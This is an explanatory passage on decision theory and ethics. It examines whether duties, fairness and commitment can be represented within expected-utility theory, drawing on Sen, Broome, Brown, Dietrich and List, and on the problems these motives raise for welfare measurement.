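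Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, rather than by its probability alone. If one of 100 million identical pills is poisoned and the rest cure headaches, handing a friend one of them is as likely to kill as driving to the pharmacy. But a fatal crash on a short drive would be abnormal, while picking the poisoned pill would arguably be no more abnormal than picking any other. On this view, a person could ignore the risk of driving but not the risk of the pill. That may match how people feel, but it treats equal chances of death differently.

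### Putting a ceiling on benefits

Lazar argues that people who believe in strict duties can reject the continuity axiom and still weigh each reason in proportion to its probability. They can directly judge how strong each reason is and how likely it is to apply, without relying on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Some philosophers object that this misses the wrong done by taking a risk. A driver who speeds and narrowly misses a child has arguably wronged her, even though she was not harmed. Lazar answers by counting the disrespect shown in taking the risk as part of the outcome's value, which relies on the freedom to describe outcomes broadly.

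Lazar and Lee-Stronach showed that ordinary expected utility can even reproduce an absolute ban when nothing is uncertain, by capping the utility of benefits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Certain killing of an innocent person is then forbidden, however many lives it would save. But a 10% risk of killing lowers expected utility by only 100, so saving enough people can justify any risk below 10%. Saving fewer people justifies only smaller risks. If saving n people is worth 100n/(n + 1), saving one person is worth 50 and can justify a risk of up to 5%.

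This utility function satisfies the continuity axiom, so it no longer gives the rule lexical priority under risk. It also has no probability cut-off, so it avoids the skier problem in its original form. Because of the ceiling, however, the benefit of two rescues is no longer the sum of their separate benefits.

The ceiling also has serious drawbacks. With the same formula, saving nine people for certain is worth 90, while a 90% chance of saving a million people is worth slightly less than 90. A person with this utility function would therefore save the nine. She would also value saving the first person at 50 but the tenth at less than 1. Smith objects that this gives people's well-being different importance depending only on how many others are being saved.

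## Can every moral motive be written as utility?

An absolute ban on lying violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, but most people will make exceptions to a moral rule if enough depends on it. For motives that allow exceptions, defenders of utility theory can answer the experiments simply by counting lies told, promises kept and chances given as part of an outcome, along with money. If a dictator keeps $10, the outcome then depends on whether she could only give money or could also have taken some, so she can value the two cases differently without violating any axiom.

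Some economists keep the mathematics of utility and change only the inputs to the utility function. Isaac (1997), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, calls this an extended-utility representation and argues that it can treat moral and selfish motives in the same way.

### The last apple

Amartya Sen's best-known test case is a polite dinner guest choosing from a bowl of fruit. If only apple 1 remains, she takes nothing, but if apple 2 is there as well, she takes apple 1. A utility function over these options would have to rank taking nothing above taking apple 1 to explain her first choice and below it to explain her second, so no such function exists.

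Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may care about how a choice comes about and who makes it. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to it herself. The set of options can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. He still likes tea, but leaves because of what he has learned about his host from the offer of cocaine.

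Redescribing the options easily resolves the fruit bowl example. Suppose the guest gets a utility of 3 from taking an apple when another remains, 2 from taking nothing, and 1 from taking the last apple. She then maximises utility both times. This still leaves a difficulty for anyone observing her choices. Isaac retells a version in which a person always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Her choices will look inconsistent to an observer who records only the sizes of the slices, even though someone who knows her rule can predict every one.

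Sen's article also covers people who have to choose before they have finished comparing their options. Suppose a man can't decide whether he owes more to his sick mother or to his country at war. A $1 bonus for staying at home wouldn't settle it, as it would if he thought the two duties equally strong. Whichever he picks is a maximal choice, meaning that nothing available is better, but not an optimal one, which would have to be at least as good as the alternative. A single utility function cannot represent this difference, because two numbers are equal if neither is larger.

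### A fair toss

The second test case, which Peter Diamond raised in 1967, concerns chances. In Mark Machina's later version, a parent has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than do either.

If each gift has a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the mother should be indifferent between tossing and giving the treat to either child. Her preference for tossing violates the independence axiom. It also seems to commit her to tossing again if Benjamin wins, because Abigail can point out that her mother prefers tossing a coin to giving him the treat. The mother will reply that Abigail has had her chance.

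That reply redescribes the outcomes, so that "Benjamin gets the treat after a fair toss" differs from "Mother simply gives Benjamin the treat". If the first has a utility of 1.2, the toss is worth 1.2 and the parent satisfies independence. Once Benjamin has won, giving him the treat is also worth 1.2, so she has no reason to toss again.

The repair creates a technical problem for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes that a person can rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one that yields a given outcome for certain. No lottery can guarantee that Benjamin gets the treat after a fair toss, because a fair toss might go to Abigail. The parent would have to rank an option that could not exist, and none of her choices could reveal how she ranks it.

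### Limits on redescription

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

Maurice can answer that staying at home after turning down the mountains is not the same as staying at home after turning down Rome. With four outcomes instead of three, his ranking is transitive:

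1. home, having turned down Rome;
2. Rome;
3. mountaineering;
4. home, having turned down the mountains.

But anyone can give this answer. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A for no reason at all. She can relabel her options as "A instead of B", "B instead of A", "B instead of C" and so on. There are now six outcomes, and none of them appears in more than one of her three comparisons. Transitivity only constrains comparisons that share an outcome, so it no longer constrains hers. A utility function that assigns 1 to the option she picks from each pair and 0 to the other fits her choices perfectly. Similarly, the independence axiom no longer constrains choices if every prize is labelled with the lottery it came from. If people may redescribe outcomes without limit, the axioms are compatible with any behaviour.

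Broome limits redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Unfairness and bad manners can justify such a preference, so the parent and the dinner guest may redescribe their outcomes. The woman with the circular preferences may not, because she has no reason to care which option she turned down. Maurice's case depends on whether cowardice is a real consideration or an excuse.

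This limit gives the axioms content again, but anyone applying them must first judge what it is reasonable to care about. A researcher who only wants to predict behaviour could instead count whatever differences people do care about, reasonable or not. But the researcher would then need evidence of what people care about besides the choices in question, or the reasoning becomes circular again.

Isaac makes a similar argument about economics. The claim that people maximise something has no empirical content until economists restrict what that something can be. They could explain tips to waiters by a "taste for tipping", but this would account for nothing except tips. Isaac prefers to explain them by a taste for fair exchange, which also has implications for how people respond to wages and prices.

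### Sympathy and commitment

Sen had raised a different objection in a 1977 essay, *Rational Fools*. If hearing about torture makes a man feel sick and he tries to stop it, he acts from sympathy, and his own well-being improves when the torture ends. If hearing about it doesn't make him feel worse off, but he thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, he acts from commitment. In the clearest cases of commitment, a person knowingly picks an option that is worse for him than another available one.

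Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy protests, but when asked, says he would have taken the small one. The second boy then asks why he is complaining, since he has the apple he would have chosen. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend do well, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it because he thought he should.

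Sen concluded that a single ranking can't describe a person's interests, welfare and choices at once. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni went further and proposed separate utilities for pleasure and moral commitment, with no common scale.

The standard objection is that commitment is one more preference. If "preference" means a person's ranking after she has taken everything into account, duty affects what she prefers just as hunger does. Isaac adds that anyone who wants to predict behaviour must say what people do when pleasure and duty conflict. Suppose a woman will give up $30, but not $40, to keep an appointment. A single function that assigns a value of $35 to keeping the appointment describes these choices, even if the two motives feel incomparable to her. Etzioni himself wrote that people seek a balance between pleasure and duty, and are less likely to honour a commitment when they must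 give up a lot to do so. A single function can represent that kind of balance.

This answers Etzioni better than it answers Sen, because a single ranking can describe what the first boy would choose but not whether choosing the small apple would have been a sacrifice.

Some people may also never settle on a stable balance between their motives. Isaac imagines someone with a coherent moral theory and a clear view of her own interests, but no principle for deciding between them. Others keep promises by habit without considering the circumstances. If such people make different choices in situations they regard as identical, no fixed ranking describes them. Only observation can show how common they are.

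### Turning duties into consequences

Philosophers have a parallel debate about moral theories. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is the best available. *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore, 2007) describes how to recast a rival theory as consequentialist by ranking outcomes according to whatever is relevant under that theory to whether an act is right. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence.

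The ranking often has to differ from person to person. Suppose a woman can prevent two murders by committing one. If each murder counts as −1 whoever commits it, she should kill, because −1 is better than −2. A theory that forbids her to kill needs a ranking in which her own murders count as worse, say −10 each. Refusing then scores −2 and killing scores −10. But if the two murders she could prevent were her own future ones, refusing would score −20, so she should kill now. To forbid that as well, the ranking must give extra weight to what she does now, so it must change over time.

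With such rankings, a person can follow duties and still maximise expected value, as many philosophers would like. Nolan (2021) reports in *What Would Lewis Do?* that fewer than 24% of professional philosophers in a 2009 survey accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, although expected utility is a widely used model of rational choice. The philosopher David Lewis rejected consequentialism as everyday ethics but held that rational people maximise expected value. Nolan finds this combination strange but not inconsistent, since what a good person maximises need not be moral goodness.

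#### Theories that resist

If the recipe worked for every theory, consequentialism would be an empty doctrine. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved that it does not, provided consequentialism means that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds and that everyone should always choose from the top of it. A theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

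- Agent neutrality: the same acts are right for anyone who faces the same options.
- No dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice that includes x.

A theory that requires each person to avoid violating rights herself, rather than to minimise violations overall, fails the first condition. A theory with several absolute prohibitions fails the second if circumstances can force someone to break one of them. Theories that require people to do well enough rather than as well as possible can fail the third. Brown's example is a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one.

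| Well-being in the available options | Minimum | Right options |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

The first row implies that 100 ranks above 80, while the second implies that they rank equally. The ranking therefore depends on the menu, as it does for the polite guest.

Brown also showed that every theory meeting the conditions can take consequentialist form. Brown ranks x at least as high as y whenever x is right in a choice between the two, and the main task is to show that this ranking is transitive. Suppose x is right against y, and y is right against z, but x is wrong against z. Then z must be right against x, so by dominance x is wrong when all three are available. In that choice y must be wrong too, because if y were right while x was wrong, x could not be right against y. For the same reason z must be wrong, since y is right against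 z. All three options would then be wrong, which the second condition excludes.

The result threatens consequentialism more than utility functions, because economists already give each person a separate function and so don't need agent neutrality. Brown considers letting the ranking vary from person to person, but objects that many such rankings would then fit a theory equally well. The theory doesn't settle how a person's own position in one world compares with someone else's in another, because nobody ever has to choose between them. This is a problem for someone looking for the one thing that everybody ought to maximise, but not for an economist who wants to describe one person's choices. Failures of dominance are a bigger problem for economists, because they require outcomes whose descriptions include the menu, and such outcomes need a limit like Broome's.

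Utility functions can capture moral dilemmas only in part. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* (2020), by Jussi Suikkanen, describes at least five ways to build a consequentialist version of a moral theory that allows dilemmas, each with a drawback. A utility function can describe whichever option a person chooses in a dilemma, but it can't represent the thought that every option was wrong. Giving every option a negative number doesn't help, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Kuran's model of moral overload does represent that thought, but only by treating guilt as a quantity with a true zero, which choices alone can't reveal.

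### The same verdicts for different reasons

James Dreier has argued that a duty-based theory and its consequentialized version differ only in notation, because "good" means little more than "worth choosing". Schroeder (2017) disagrees in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, because a theory of ethics is supposed to explain its verdicts as well as list them. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant might approve of exactly the same acts, but the first would say that those acts produce the most happiness and the second that they respect people.

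Schroeder borrows Robert Nozick's example of a theory that tells people to maximise the happiness of all living beings but never to sacrifice one human for others' benefit. Happiness comes in degrees, and more for one creature can make up for less for another, whereas the prohibition only sorts acts into allowed and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory therefore has good reason to call happiness a good but not to call the prohibition one.

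Combining the two in one ranking can also hide a moral category. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many people would call this wrong but think the result better than if the doctor had obeyed. A combined ranking might place the act just below the worst permissible option, level with giving slightly too little to charity, even though the two acts may call for quite different responses from the people they affect.

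Even when a framework can include a moral concern, the people using it may leave it out. Health economists often compare treatments by the healthy years of life they add per dollar. They can give extra weight to patients who are worse off, but Schroeder observes that they rarely go beyond the simplest calculation, which adds up years regardless of who gets them. In 1996 Christopher Murray reviewed evidence that most people care how health is distributed, but he left distribution out of an influential measure of lost health because the evidence conflicted on the details.

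Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, asked whether standard decision theory favours consequentialism. They concluded that it can accommodate plausible versions of duty ethics and virtue ethics, but that other versions fit less easily. Duties with finite weights raise no special problem, unlike duties with lexical priority. A virtue theory fits if it ranks acts by how much honesty or courage they show. A theory that requires only acting as a virtuous person would, for that person's reasons, is harder to fit because it doesn't rank the remaining acts or specify how to trade them off under risk.

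Colyvan and colleagues also think that the attempt raises useful questions. For instance, how should someone who believes in duties rank an act that is equally likely to fulfill an obligation or be morally neutral? Schroeder replies that the question may make no sense to a Kantian, who judges an act by the principle behind it rather than its possible results. Colyvan and colleagues agree with Schroeder on the larger point that their models misrepresent or obscure the reasons a dutiful or virtuous person would give.

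### Properties instead of outcomes

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, propose a representation that keeps more of those reasons. One part specifies which properties of the options matter in each context, and the other ranks combinations of properties. An act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked combination.

The dinner guest cares about two properties of each option: whether she gets an apple and whether she takes the last one. She would most like an apple that isn't the last, and she would rather have no apple than take the last one. She therefore takes an apple when the bowl holds two and takes nothing when it holds one. In this representation, her ranking stays the same, and her choice changes because taking an apple when only one is left also means taking the last one.

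The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of taking a biscuit. Whether this is polite depends on the context rather than on the biscuit itself, so a model has to consider the option together with its context. Dietrich and List use this distinction between options and contexts to classify moral theories. Roughly, a theory is consequentialist if only properties of the options themselves matter, and relativist if different properties matter in different contexts.

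Two moral theories can approve of the same acts by appealing to different properties. Dietrich and List call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content ("deontic" means concerned with what is right or wrong). If the theories' verdicts match in every possible case, no choice can reveal which one a person holds. In practice, researchers see only a few cases and can look for new ones where the verdicts differ. For example, one guest may leave the last apple to be polite, and another may leave it for the host to eat. If both learn that the host is allergic to apples, only the second guest loses her reason to leave it.

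The method still requires restraint, because a modeller who is free to add any property to the list can fit any behaviour, just as one who is free to redescribe outcomes can. But it makes the additions easy to see. A short list that fits behaviour in many contexts is also better evidence of someone's reasons than a long one that fits it in a few.

### Is the theory empty?

Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, argues that no evidence could refute the claim that people maximise utility. Utility is unobservable, so some hidden benefit could always explain a choice. If someone prefers an option worth $4 to one worth $5, an economist can say that she enjoys losing. If she orders steak one day and fish the next, she may have read about mad cow disease in between. Hodgson thinks we can't learn much about human morality from a description that would suit bacteria as well as people, but doesn't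 call the theory meaningless.

The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Isaac quotes, defended a more modest view of utility in 1994. On this view, a rational person behaves as though she were maximising a utility function, but the theory does not describe what goes on in her head. The function is only a convenient way to say that her choices are consistent.

Consistency is a real test if researchers decide beforehand what counts as the same option. Andreoni and Miller described each option by two amounts of money, and almost all their students passed a test they could have failed. But payoff-based utility failed when dictators gave less because they could also take money. Binmore's defence therefore works unless economists redescribe the options after seeing the choices, in which case Hodgson's charge applies.

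But Binmore's position relies on psychology more than it seems to. Someone who watches the dinner guest has to decide whether the apple she took and the last apple she refused are the same option. Her choices can't settle this, because they look consistent if the options are different and inconsistent if they are the same, so the observer needs to know something about manners.

Hodgson also argues that maximising utility is incompatible with altruism. By the usual definition, an altruist may end up with a net loss, but a utility maximiser never willingly accepts less utility. Here Hodgson treats utility as a benefit to the chooser. In Binmore's sense of utility, a father who dives into a freezing river for his child ranks the attempt above staying on the bank, though he may lose a great deal by it. Hodgson's complaint is fair against economists who start with Binmore's definition and then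 say the father is serving his own interests.

### When choices stop measuring welfare

Economists use utility to evaluate policies as well as to describe behaviour. If a woman pays $50 for a concert ticket, they infer that the concert is worth at least $50 to her, and they count any value above the price as a gain. This assumes that she chose what was best for her. If duty also enters her utility function, higher utility no longer means that she is better off.

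Suppose a man turns down a day's work worth $100 to him because he promised to help a friend move house. His help is worth $30 to the friend. By the usual reasoning, keeping the promise must be worth at least $100 to him, so both of them gain. That may be true if he enjoys helping. If he goes only because he promised, he is $100 worse off, his friend is $30 better off, and together they lose $70. He may still be right to go, but his choice is poor evidence that he benefited.

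The problem arises on a larger scale when governments ask people what they would pay to protect wildlife they will never see. Someone who answers $40 may expect to enjoy knowing that the animals are safe, or may think that people ought to protect them whether or not anyone enjoys it. Adding her $40 to the policy's benefits makes sense in the first case, but in the second it treats her opinion about what the government should do as a benefit to her.

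Taking moral motives out of the utility function would correct it as a measure of welfare but make its predictions of choice worse. The alternative is to use two functions, one for what people choose and another for how well their lives go. In 1955, John Harsanyi drew a related distinction between a person's own preferences and the ethical preferences she has when she considers everyone impartially.

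Estimating the second function requires evidence beyond the original choice. One can ask people how satisfied they are, or observe what they do when a duty lapses. For example, the friend might find another helper and release the man from his promise. If the man then goes to work with relief, that suggests helping would have been a sacrifice. If he still turns up to help, the day was probably worth more to him than $100.
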